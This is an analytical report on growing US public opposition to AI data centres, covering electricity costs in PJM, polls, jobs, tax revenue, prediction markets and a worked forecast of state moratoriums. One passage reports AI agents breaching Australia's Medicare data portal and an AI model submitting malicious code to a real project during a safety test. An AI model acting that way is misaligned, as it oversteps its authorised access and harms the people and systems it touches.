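If opponents kept winning at that rate, the loss would grow to $164 billion a year after four years, because each year's spending would be missing a quarter of the cost of four sets of cancelled projects. That is 22% of 2026 spending, or 11% if half the projects moved or were speculative. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show why a backlash could matter by 2030 even if it is barely visible in 2026.

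For now, other forces affect spending much more than opposition does. The four companies raised their 2026 spending plans while cancellations were reaching record levels. They might have raised them further without the opposition, but nobody has shown this, and shortages of power and equipment were also limiting their spending.

Investors may respond before builders do. *The AI Boom Meets Its Political Limit* (2026), a Moveable Feed newsletter, reports that the Nasdaq share index fell to 11% below its record high after the election, amid fears that data centres would become harder to finance. This is weak evidence of a political effect, because part of the fall may have come before the vote and shareholders had other reasons to sell. The companies' annual results in early 2027 will give the first real indication of whether the election changed their spending plans.

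### Dublin's limits on new connections

Ireland has had something close to a moratorium on new data centres for longer than any American state. Data centres cluster around Dublin, and by 2021 they used 14% of the country's metered electricity. The energy regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to consider whether each new data centre would strain supply. In early 2022, EirGrid indicated that it did not expect to connect new data centres in the Dublin area until 2028. The main concern was blackouts, although environmental groups had also campaigned against data centres.

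Data centres' electricity use in Ireland kept growing anyway, because companies that already had connection agreements could keep adding servers. It reached 22% of the country's electricity use in 2024, according to Ireland's statistics office. Some developers also looked for gas connections to generate their own power.

In December 2025, Ireland's regulator began requiring new data centres seeking a connection to provide generation or storage to match their demand, on site or nearby. They must also eventually meet 80% of their yearly use from additional Irish renewable power. Dublin's earlier limits pushed some investment elsewhere and made later projects more expensive, but data centres were using a larger share of Ireland's electricity three years after the limits began than before.

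## What could weaken support, and what could hold it up?

Opposition to data centres was already widespread by November 2026, and over the next few years it could deepen, spread to AI in general or reverse. Of the things that could weaken support, electricity bills have the most evidence behind them. They reach people who live far from any data centre and keep arriving after news coverage fades. A government rescue of AI investors could damage support more, but it may never happen. Local benefits look more likely to hold support up than the popularity of AI products or rivalry with China.

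### How data centres add to electricity bills

Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways, according to Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, cited in *The AI boom's hidden electricity bill* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A utility may build lines and other equipment for a data centre and spread the cost over all its customers. In some regions, data centres also push up the market price of capacity, which is a power company's promise to have a plant ready when the grid needs it.

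PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from Illinois to Washington, D.C., buys capacity at auction. It forecasts peak demand for a future year and accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough. PJM pays every accepted plant the price of the last offer it takes, so extra demand raises what it pays old plants too. In July 2026, the price for the year starting in June 2028 hit its legal cap, and PJM was still about 6.8 gigawatts short. The auction cost $16.4 billion, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of that (38%) to data centres.

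Customers are paying largely for data centres that don't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, unbuilt centres accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres, Utility Dive reports. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, reports that PJM expects peak summer demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 222 in 2036. If that forecast is too high, households will have paid for capacity nobody needed.

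The monitor also calculated that data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026 (Utility Dive gives the breakdown). For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, and whose utility passes on the full amount, that comes to:

0.9 megawatt-hours × $10.48 = $9.43 a month

The true figure could be higher, because the monitor left out any effect on transmission costs and on the price of the electricity itself. But the wholesale price rose by almost $37 per megawatt-hour in a year, so these capacity charges account for at most 28% of the increase.

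That $9.43 is close to the most people say they would accept. In POLITICO's January 2026 poll, support for a local data centre halved if it added $10 a month to energy bills (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). At $25, 48% of people who had been open to a project turned against it.

Outside PJM, the evidence that data centres raise bills is much weaker. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a presentation by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group, finds that prices have tended to fall in states where demand grew, because more sales help to pay for the same wires. It also gives PJM as an example of why the past may be a poor guide. Average American prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025 after roughly matching it for years. In *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, E&E News treats this as a possible warning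 sign.

E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, found no evidence that data centres raise residential costs, according to Route Fifty. E3 also mentions a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in some counties after their first data centre arrived. Data centres therefore seem to have raised bills noticeably in PJM, but little or not at all in most other places so far.

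Customers see the total on a bill but not what caused it. A NationofChange article about data centres reported that one New York customer's bill rose from $250 in October 2025 to $529 in July 2026. New York is outside PJM, and summer air conditioning probably explains part of the increase. Customers can still blame data centres, so the political effect of data centres may be larger than their actual effect on bills.

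Electricity bills affect people's views of data centres, but expected quality of life matters more. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) analyses a November 2025 survey of 1,000 people. Those who thought a data centre would lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than those who thought it would raise them. Accounting for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life cut that gap by about half. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. But "quality of life" is so broad that it may partly restate whether someone likes the project, and the survey predates most of the rise in opposition.

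If electricity bills are driving opposition, opposition should grow faster inside the PJM grid region than outside it. It should also grow more slowly where regulators make data centres pay for their own power, as Ohio's commission did for one utility in 2025.

### Do promises to pay their own way work?

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI have signed an agreement with the Trump administration to cover the energy costs of their data centres. The agreement is voluntary and not legally binding, according to TechSpot's *Survey finds Americans worry about AI data centers*.

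Many people tell pollsters that such promises would make them more favourable. In a survey described in *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026), three quarters of respondents said they would be more supportive if developers offset costs instead of raising them. The Rainey Center, a think tank, found a net shift of 22 points towards support after telling voters about the companies' pledge.

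These questions measure shifts in opinion, and someone who moves from strongly to somewhat opposed still opposes the project. The results are less favourable to developers when polls ask where people end up. Third Way's *What's in It for Me?* (2026) reports that even on the assumption that data centres would use no water and pass no electricity costs to ratepayers, 43% supported having them in their state and 41% opposed it. That is far better than the industry gets in most polls, but it isn't a majority.

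Physical arrangements, such as on-site power generation, may persuade people more than pledges do. In a May 2026 poll by Embold Research, 73% expected a local data centre to raise electricity prices, but 46% expected this if the centre generated part of its power on site from renewable sources (Techstrong IT (2026)). The type of power divides the parties. When the question specified renewable power instead of leaving the source open, the share of Democrats who became more likely to support a data centre rose from 33% to 52%, while the share of Republicans fell from 48% to 32%.

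A binding rule also doesn't depend on trust in developers, which people lack. In July, ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, asked 2,202 registered voters to choose between clear rules with protection against higher bills, which 57% preferred, and a moratorium, which 23% preferred. Most local ballots in November offered only a restriction or nothing, which may help explain why restrictions won so heavily. If binding rules satisfy people, opposition should fall, not just stop rising, in the first places that adopt them.

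### Jobs

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found in a November 2026 report that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

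The report names AI only as a possible cause, and the timing justifies that caution. The decline began when AI models could do much less office work than they can now. Interest rates had also just risen steeply, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure is right only if the old trend would otherwise have continued, which nobody can verify. AI could still account for a growing share of the more recent losses.

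It is harder to organise politically around jobs that were never created than around a factory closure, because a graduate whose applications go unanswered can't tell whether AI was responsible and has no former colleagues to protest with. But young people are already turning against AI. In *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, Nolan (2026) reports that Gallup found excitement about AI among Generation Z fell from 36% to 22% in a year, while anger rose from 22% to 31%. Gallup linked this to fears about entry-level jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 70% of adults under 30 opposed a local data centre, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over.

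Developers often promise jobs, but worry about job losses now seems to reduce support for their projects. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports that 43.7% of people would think about job losses from AI or automation when judging a local project, and 27.1% about more jobs for the community. To separate this worry from other causes, pollsters could survey accountants, programmers and recent graduates over time. If fear of job losses is reducing support, their opinion of AI should worsen faster than that of nurses or electricians, even where electricity bills are flat.

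### A market fall or a rescue

In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company, which uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer.

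A fall in share prices would not necessarily turn more people against AI spending. It would shrink retirement savings, and some people would blame AI companies. But it would also slow construction, and the thermostatic model predicts that fewer people object to building when there is less of it. A government rescue would damage support more, because taxpayers would cover losses after shareholders had kept the profits.

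The closest precedent is the bank rescue of 2008, when President George W. Bush's administration asked Congress for $700 billion. Two polls taken over the same four days in September had opposite results. Pew asked about the government investing billions to keep financial institutions and markets secure, and 57% thought this was right. The *Los Angeles Times* and Bloomberg mentioned private companies and taxpayers' money in their question, and 55% said a bailout was not the government's responsibility.

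The House rejected the rescue plan by 228 votes to 205. The statistician Nate Silver counted 38 members in close races, who voted 30 to 8 against it, while the rest of the House voted 198 to 197 against. Share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised plan four days later. Members who feared for their seats had tried to avoid voting for the rescue, but an immediate financial threat outweighed public anger.

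The rescue's political damage outlasted most of its financial cost. The government eventually recovered nearly all the money and made a profit on its investments in banks, but Senator Bob Bennett, a Utah Republican, lost his party's nomination in 2010 after opponents attacked his vote for the rescue. Voters did not always blame the right people. In July 2010, Pew found that only 34% knew the rescue had become law under Bush, while 47% thought it was under Barack Obama. The recession was also hurting incumbents, so it is hard to isolate the rescue's effect on elections.

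AI losses could reach the public in several ways, some of which need no new vote in Congress:

- Banks, insurers or pension funds could lose so much on AI debt that a government or central bank has to support them.
- A borrower could default on a federal loan or guarantee.
- Utilities could build plants for data centres that never open, and state commissions could let them charge other customers.
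- Companies could deduct their losses from taxable income, as utilities did with cancelled reactors.

Amazon or Microsoft could cover a large loss from profits, so a smaller company that rents out computing power would probably need help first. Rescuing it would be harder to justify than rescuing a bank, since its failure wouldn't threaten anyone's deposits. The development to watch for is therefore a public guarantee for AI debt that majorities in both parties then oppose.

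### Incidents and violence

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Australia's public health insurer, Medicare, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project, though the institute says no harm resulted.

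American polls show no clear reaction to these incidents. Most adults told AP-NORC in October that AI was developing too fast, but majorities had held that view since at least February, and AI was still not a prominent national issue in the autumn. These polls are a weak test, because Annenberg's last survey ended in July, before the Medicare breach became public. An Australian poll that repeated an earlier question would be more informative.

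The incidents may have had little effect because few people suffered visible harm. A serious accident would be different, but even after Three Mile Island, national support for new reactors regained within months much of what it had initially lost. If an AI accident changes opinion permanently, the shift should still show in polls six months later, after the coverage has ended.

The industry also faced violence. On April 10, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home. The suspect had a manifesto that warned of human extinction, according to Nolan. Two days later, someone fired a gun near the property, though it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

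Annenberg's two surveys happened to fall before and after these events, and expectations of AI's effect on the country did not change significantly. Opposition to data centres rose, but it had been rising about as fast before the attack. The violence may have made some people more sympathetic to AI companies and others less so, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

### Mass use and medical benefits

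OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet reported in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. People who use AI a great deal worry less about its effect on the country. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that this gap persists after accounting for party, age, education, income and other characteristics. People who had heard a lot about AI were no less worried once Annenberg accounted for how much they used it. Some of the gap must exist because people who already like AI use it more.

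But that difference does not extend to data centres. How much people used AI in the spring did not predict whether they opposed a local data centre in the summer. An obvious explanation is that ChatGPT works equally well wherever the servers are, so users have no reason to accept a nearby site unless they think blocking it would make them worse off. If AI companies raised prices or rationed access and blamed a shortage of data centres, heavy users might become more supportive than other people. That gap would be the first sign that mass use was protecting the build-out.

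Medical progress has a similar limitation. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. But specialised software that reads scans doesn't need the huge data centres companies are building for frontier models. Rentosertib, a drug Insilico Medicine found with AI, entered its final stage of trials in September, but the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years.

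Most people already expect AI to help medical research, so news of medical progress may confirm their views without changing them. A drug that a relative takes might change more minds, particularly if people associate it with a general-purpose model. If so, the share of people who think AI is good for the country would rise, beginning among patients and their families.

### Rivalry with China

The Soviet rivalry did more to persuade Kennedy and Congress to fund Apollo than to persuade the public, and competition with China may work the same way for AI. In a June 2026 poll by Noble Predictive Insights, only 29% thought data centres were important for national security in the race with China. The Rainey Center tested eight arguments for data centres and found that those about taxes, jobs and lower inflation each persuaded more voters than the one about China, though that one still persuaded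 some.

Annenberg's results are worse for the industry. When it asked how AI would affect American competition with China, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 38 points. Some respondents may have meant that China would win, in which case they might support more building. Others may have meant that competition itself would become more dangerous, and they probably would not support it.

Support also depends on who makes the argument. In POLITICO's January poll, 49% of Kamala Harris voters supported building more data centres in the United States. When the question described this as President Trump's push to develop AI models, support fell to 28%. The second wording also mentioned AI, so Trump may not account for the whole drop. But a president is the most natural advocate for a national race, and Trump puts off many of the voters the companies need to persuade.

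Rivalry with China could still sustain spending without making it popular. Officials who fear China can offer federal land and loans or try to override state laws. If this is happening, members of Congress will cite China when they vote for data centres that most of their constituents oppose. A sudden Chinese lead could also change public opinion, as the first Soviet satellite did, and polls taken in the following weeks would show the change.

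### Local benefits and tax revenue

People seem to judge a data centre largely by what their own town would get from it. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes the University of Virginia experiment that compared data centres with three other kinds of facility. Each of 809 adults judged only one kind, imagining it within 10 miles of home. About 200 people judged each kind, so the experiment can detect only fairly large differences.

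Data centres ranked last for expected local benefits. They were also the only facility whose expected benefits grew as the area considered widened from the neighbourhood to the nation. When judging a warehouse, a third of people mentioned jobs unprompted, always favourably. For data centres, 15% did, and a fifth of those doubted that the jobs would appear. People also rated data centre developers the most likely of any to break promises and hurt the community to get ahead.

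Tax revenue is the largest benefit developers can point to. Data centres provide almost half of property tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, where the tax rate has fallen from $1.285 to $0.805 per $100 of property value, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence. On a $500,000 house, the difference is $200 a month, about twenty times the $9.43 that data centres may add to the monthly electricity bill. But part of the cut may only have offset rising house prices, and the Revolving Door Project notes that few places could copy Loudoun, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres.

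States can lose revenue while counties gain it. Data centre tax breaks cost Georgia $2.5 billion in one year and Virginia $1.6 billion, according to official estimates cited by Good Jobs First and reported by NationofChange. Loudoun's experience has not kept support high across Virginia. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*, by Halper, Clement and colleagues, reports that only 35% of the state's voters would now be comfortable with a new data centre in their community.

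There is some evidence that living near a data centre makes people more willing to accept another. In POLITICO's January poll, 53% of people living within a mile of a data centre would support another nearby, compared with 31% of those at least 20 miles from one. This doesn't prove that proximity increases support, because people near data centres may be more likely to live in cities, where residents are more used to development of every kind. A better test would track the views of a county's residents from before construction until the first tax cut.

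### What it would cost to buy support

The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia asked people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, rising to $25,000 among people with household incomes between $75,000 and $150,000 and $50,000 among those with higher incomes. Of those asked, 22% would need more than $1 million.

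The institute calculates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is 2.4% of the cost of a $10 billion data centre, so a company could afford it in a small county. In a county of 400,000 people, the same offer would cost $4 billion. About 82% of the sample did not support a data centre, so winning over half of them would raise support from roughly 18% to 59%.

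Nobody in the survey received any money, and people may have named a high price as they would in a negotiation. But $10,000 would cover the extra $9.43 a month for almost 90 years, so anyone who meant that answer literally must object to much more than the electricity bill. A real offer might also offend residents who already distrust the developer, because they could see it as a bribe.

Spending on the community might cause less offence. The institute's second experiment randomly assigned people to four groups and measured their opinions before and after they considered different local investments, but the *Data Center Opinion Monitor* doesn't give the result. In the Rainey Center's message tests, messages about upgrades to the electricity grid produced a net shift of 33 points, general community benefits 28 and the companies' pledge on bills 22, which suggests one possible ranking. The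 first public vote on a binding offer of this kind will provide better evidence than any of these surveys.

### How support could erode

In this scenario, electricity bills keep rising and the companies' promise to cover the costs stays voluntary. PJM raises or removes its price cap, or holds the emergency auction it has proposed, and data centres visibly account for much of the added cost. Office hiring stays weak, and more graduates blame AI. Companies build data centres in new counties, but most of the benefits go elsewhere. Politicians in both parties find that opposing data centres wins votes.

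A larger share of opponents would also have to act. In Verasight's May survey, 40% said they would sign a petition against a local project and 28% said they would contact an official. Far fewer would do so, but a few hundred people can fill a county hearing. Support could erode without an accident or a rescue, though either could spread the anger from data centres to AI itself.

### How support could hold

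Stable support mainly requires electricity bills to stop rising. PJM's auctions for the two years from June 2027 to May 2029 each cost $16.4 billion, so its capacity charges should stay roughly level over that period if the cap holds and no emergency auction adds to them. State commissions would also need to make data centres pay for their own power lines and plants, and counties would have to spend the tax revenue on something residents notice. Companies would expand existing sites where they can, and investors would have to bear their own losses.

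Even if most people still tell pollsters they don't want a data centre nearby, companies can keep building as long as few opponents care enough to vote or campaign on the issue.

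## How can backlash be forecast, and how have forecasts done?

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a backlash against AI from past cases, poll trends, prediction markets or expert scenarios. Each method tends to go wrong in its own way, and most of these errors have already appeared in forecasts about AI. Several well-known forecasts also didn't include a probability, so nobody can say exactly how good they were.

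### How to score a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 would have done better by always answering 50%.

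Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by publishing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes a moratorium has a 70% chance, publishing 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Publishing 100% gives a worse expected score of 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

A single score is weak evidence of forecasting skill. For *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 43 people estimated the chance that the United States would limit, before 2026, how much computing power a person or company could have. It didn't, so a forecast of 1% would score 0.0001 and a forecast of 20% would score 0.04, which are both good scores. Showing which forecaster was more skilled would take dozens of similar questions, including some where the answer was yes.

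### Base rates

Congress cancelled two of the eight large projects compared earlier, a base rate of 25%, but that sample is small and made up of famous projects. For forecasts about state law, past state bills are a closer match. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), counts more than 200 bills on data centres in 2025, of which states enacted over 40, or roughly 20%.

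Most of those bills were about siting, energy use, taxes or environmental standards, which are easier to pass than a ban. By August 2026, legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states, according to McGuireWoods. Of those, only New York had a statewide moratorium in force, which its governor had imposed by executive order. That is one state in 15, or 7%, but no governor in those states had signed a moratorium bill.

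A forecaster could therefore start anywhere from zero to 20%, depending on the reference class. All of these rates predate the November elections. If legislators now believe that colleagues lost their seats because of data centres, the old rates are too low, and counting past bills more carefully won't show by how much.

### Extending a poll trend

Heatmap's four polls on local data centres found 42%, 51%, 71% and then 75% opposed between August 2025 and August 2026. These results offer a simple test of whether poll trends predict later polls. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted at each stage.

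| Forecast | Method | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| In February, for May | Same monthly rise as since August | 55.5% | 71% |
| In May, for August | Same monthly rise as since February | 91% | 75% |
| In May, for August | No further change | 71% | 75% |

Extending the latest trend missed by about 16 points both times, once too low and once too high. Assuming no change was much more accurate in the summer but would have missed by 20 points in February.

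Forecasters can avoid impossible answers, such as 110% opposition, by extending the trend in odds instead of percentages. Opposition rose from 42% to 75% in a year, which raised the odds from 0.72 to 3, a factor of about 4.1. Another year at that pace would bring the odds to about 12.4, or 93% opposition. That is possible but hard to believe, since some people work in the industry, own land they want to sell or don't mind.

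Even a perfect forecast of the polls would not show how opinion will affect action, which is harder to predict. Orders for nuclear reactors collapsed while supporters still outnumbered opponents, and AI companies raised their spending while opposition was growing. A poll trend is more useful for predicting a local ballot, where voters decide directly, than a state law or next year's capital spending.

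### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 54 cents, the price implies a chance of about 54%, because anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying. Prices are most reliable when many people trade and agree on what counts as the event. Neither condition held for the contracts on a data centre moratorium.

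Polymarket, one of the largest exchanges, opened *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* (2025) in December 2025. The contract pays out if a bill suspending approvals for new AI data centres becomes law "anywhere in the United States" by the end of 2026. The price was 25.5% around 12 March, according to PolyPulse, a site that tracks such markets. By mid-May, the price on Polymarket had risen to 93%.

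State politics doesn't explain that jump, because by mid-May Maine's governor had vetoed the only moratorium bill to pass a legislature, and New York's legislature had not yet passed its own. Some traders may have thought a county ban would satisfy "anywhere in the United States". But local governments had been passing bans for months, and the contract was still open on 12 June, when Struct counted 260 traders and $38,162 of trading. Either the exchange did not accept that reading or it had not yet had to decide.

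Few people were setting these prices. In March, the four experienced traders PolyPulse was following held just $592 in total, and they disagreed with one another. The trading totals are also unreliable. The mid-May copy of the contract shows $50,303, which is more than Struct's figure a month later, even though a running total can't fall.

Kalshi, a rival exchange, had a clearer rule and an even thinner market. Its contract covers only statewide moratoriums, and it counts an executive order once the governor has signed and published it and it has taken effect. CoinRithm's *Will any state enact a data center moratorium in 2026?* (2026) lists the contract at 54% in June, with $30 of liquidity (the money available to trade against), so a very small trade could have moved the price. The best offer to sell was 52%, so the 54% figure was higher than the price a buyer would have paid.

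Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order in July seems to make the answer yes under Kalshi's rule, though a trader could object that New York still allows smaller data centres. But the order doesn't count under Polymarket's rule, because it isn't a bill.

New York's legislature has also passed a bill that would impose a one-year data centre moratorium, make utilities put large data centres in their own customer class and set renewable energy goals for them, according to NY Renews' campaign page *Gov Hochul* (2026). On 2 December the bill had not yet reached Governor Hochul, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026). If she signs it by 31 December, Polymarket's contract should pay out even if the moratorium starts later. Manifold had a separate market on whether she would sign. CoinRithm showed it at 50% with $0 traded, so the figure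 gives no information about her chances of signing.

| Price | Brier score if the answer is yes | Brier score if it is no |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, mid-March: 25.5% | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Polymarket, mid-May: 93% | 0.005 | 0.86 |
| Kalshi, June: 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Polymarket traders' forecast in May will look very accurate or very inaccurate depending on one signature, or on how the exchange interprets "anywhere in the United States". Anyone using a market price as a forecast should read the market's rule first, then check how much money is behind the price.

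### Expert scenarios and predictions

A scenario is a detailed story about how events could unfold. It can describe causes that a poll trend or a base rate leaves out, but the details that make it persuasive don't make it more likely.

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is probably the best-known scenario about advanced AI. In it, AI systems speed up AI research so much that they far surpass humans within about a year. It forecasts that only 4% of Americans will name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027, even after AI has become a skilled autonomous hacker. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought this underestimated how angry the public would be.

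The group replied that companies would keep the most frightening abilities secret, and that the Gallup figure is hard to move even for problems that worry many people. Climate change, for example, had scored 1% the month before. The group seems to have been right so far, since AI agents have broken into real systems but the Gallup category that covers technology was at 1% in the autumn of 2026.

The second half of the reply is weaker than it seems, because Gallup's figure can rise very fast when a danger is immediate. The share of Americans naming the coronavirus rose from 13% in March 2020 to 45% in April. Climate change is a good comparison for a slow problem, but not for an AI disaster that disrupts people's lives within a week.

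The forecast will also be awkward to score. It gives one number without a probability or a month, and Gallup's category covers technology in general. A poll of about 1,000 people could easily measure a true share of 4% as 3% or 5%. A better version would give a probability that the category reaches 4% in at least one month of 2027.

A scenario built from the most likely event at each step can still be unlikely as a whole, as the AI Futures Project says of its own work. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. The scenario would leave out all three because each is unlikely, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A backlash is the kind of event that such a scenario tends to omit.

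The analyst Anton Leicht argued that the scenario should include public backlash, because AI progress depends on growing investment and political support, and a public angry about AI would withhold both. The group behind the scenario accepts that the effect is real but expects the crucial year of research to happen in private, with private demonstrations to keep investors interested. However, companies cannot hide the data centres their models run on, and opposition in 2026 grew around those buildings, well before most people had seen anything like the AI in the scenario.

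Bets are one way to test a scenario that gives few probabilities. The researcher Jan Kulveit has bet that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than an earlier scenario by one of the same forecasters, and a panel of judges will decide in 2028. The AI Futures Project wins $800 if Kulveit is wrong and pays $100 if he is right, so the bet is worth taking if the group's chance of winning is above about 11% (100 ÷ 900). Even so, the member who announced the bet thought the group was practically giving Kulveit money.

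In 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that a backlash driven by moral disgust could slow AI more than formal regulation would. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to trigger it, probably within 20 years. He thought people would come to see AI research as evil rather than just risky. Researchers would leave for work that didn't embarrass their families, investors would avoid AI as some now avoid tobacco, and suppliers would stop serving AI companies for fear of sharing the blame. Laws restricting AI would then be easier to pass. He cited chemical weapons as a precedent, since governments found them easier to ban after the First World War had made them repulsive.

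Critics answered that video games and the internet had flourished despite public condemnation, and that AI is far more profitable than most things societies have stigmatised. One sympathetic critic expected the misuse of weaker AI systems to provoke a backlash, and therefore doubted that it would be global or well targeted enough to slow AI much.

Three years later, Miller looks right that an organised backlash was coming but mostly wrong, so far, about how it would work. Electricity bills and water have mobilised people more than sex or violence. Investors have put in more money rather than less, and there is little sign of researchers leaving in shame. Of the mechanisms he listed, the last, laws and permits, has changed the most. He gave no probability, and his argument concerned progress up to 2043, so his forecast can't be fully judged for many years.

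The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, predicted in 2025 that opposition to data centres would take the US "by storm" and sway certain midterm or governors' races in 2026. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded this "Partial". Data centres had become a campaign issue and their critics had won primaries, but the grade was published before the November results.

Opposition to data centres clearly did spread quickly across the country, as predicted. It is still uncertain whether it swayed a major race, since voters had plenty of other reasons to choose Democrats. Ohio's Senate race is the most likely case. "Partial" is still a fair grade for the prediction, although it was a good one for 2025, when most pollsters had barely begun asking about data centres.

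The same page grades 69 of the report's predictions since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. The predictions have no Brier score because they carry no probabilities. If each were treated as 100% certain, the 56 clear hits and misses would average 23 ÷ 56 = 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. That treatment is harsh, since the report chose its predictions partly for their boldness. But the hit rate can't show good judgement either, because it depends on how bold the predictions were and the report grades its own work.

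### A worked forecast: two more state moratoriums

The question is whether at least two more states will adopt a binding moratorium by 31 December 2027. The resolution rule needs to be stricter than Polymarket's. A moratorium counts if a signed law or executive order stops state agencies from approving new large data centres anywhere in the state. New York's order would qualify, but New York doesn't count towards the two, even if Hochul signs the bill.

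A simple version starts with the 14 states where, by July 2026, legislators had introduced bills to restrict data centres, and gives each a 10% chance. If the states decide independently:

- No state adopts one: 0.9¹⁴ = 22.9%
- Exactly one does: 14 × 0.1 × 0.9¹³ = 35.6%
- At least two do: 100% − 22.9% − 35.6% = 41.5%

The 10% is only an illustration, and it treats Maine and Oklahoma as equally likely. By December 2026 there was enough news to give them different chances. The law firm Troutman (2026) named ten states with moratorium bills that spring. The estimates below cover those states except New York, plus Texas, Ohio, Virginia and Colorado, where politicians have since promised or proposed moratoriums, for a total of 13. The estimates are judgements, and readers can substitute their own.

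| State | Situation in late 2026 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Legislature passed a pause in 2026; the new governor wants one | 50% |
| Texas, Georgia, Ohio | Newly elected governors promised moratoriums | 25% each |
| Virginia, Colorado | Lawmakers have proposed or are drafting bills for 2027 | 10% each |
| Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Vermont | Bills introduced by spring 2026 | 5% each |

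Several proposals for data centre moratoriums are waiting for Virginia's January session, according to Henrico Citizen's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session*. Colorado seems likely to pass data centre legislation in 2027, but not a moratorium, despite public anger. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026) reports that one legislator is drafting a moratorium on the largest data centres and that at least 18 cities and towns have passed their own. But the governor-elect, Phil Weiser, wants to regulate data centres and is open to tax incentives for them in places that are losing coal plants.

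With these inputs, the chance that no state adopts a moratorium is the product of each state's chance of not doing so:

0.5 × 0.75³ × 0.9² × 0.95⁷ = 11.9%

The chance that exactly one of the 13 states adopts is 30.9%, found by multiplying each state's chance of adopting by the other 12 states' chances of not adopting, then adding the 13 results. That leaves a 57% chance that at least two adopt.

The forecast depends most on Maine. It would rise to 76% if the state's new governor signed a moratorium in the spring and fall to 38% if the bill died. Whether executive orders count matters nearly as much. If excluding them cut the chances in Texas, Georgia and Ohio to 10% each, the forecast would be 40%.

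### What happens if states copy one another

States influence one another's decisions. After Hochul's order, Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) suggested that other governors could copy her approach of acting by executive order while negotiating a broader law. AI advocates feared the order would embolden Democrats elsewhere, according to Long and Webb's *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026).

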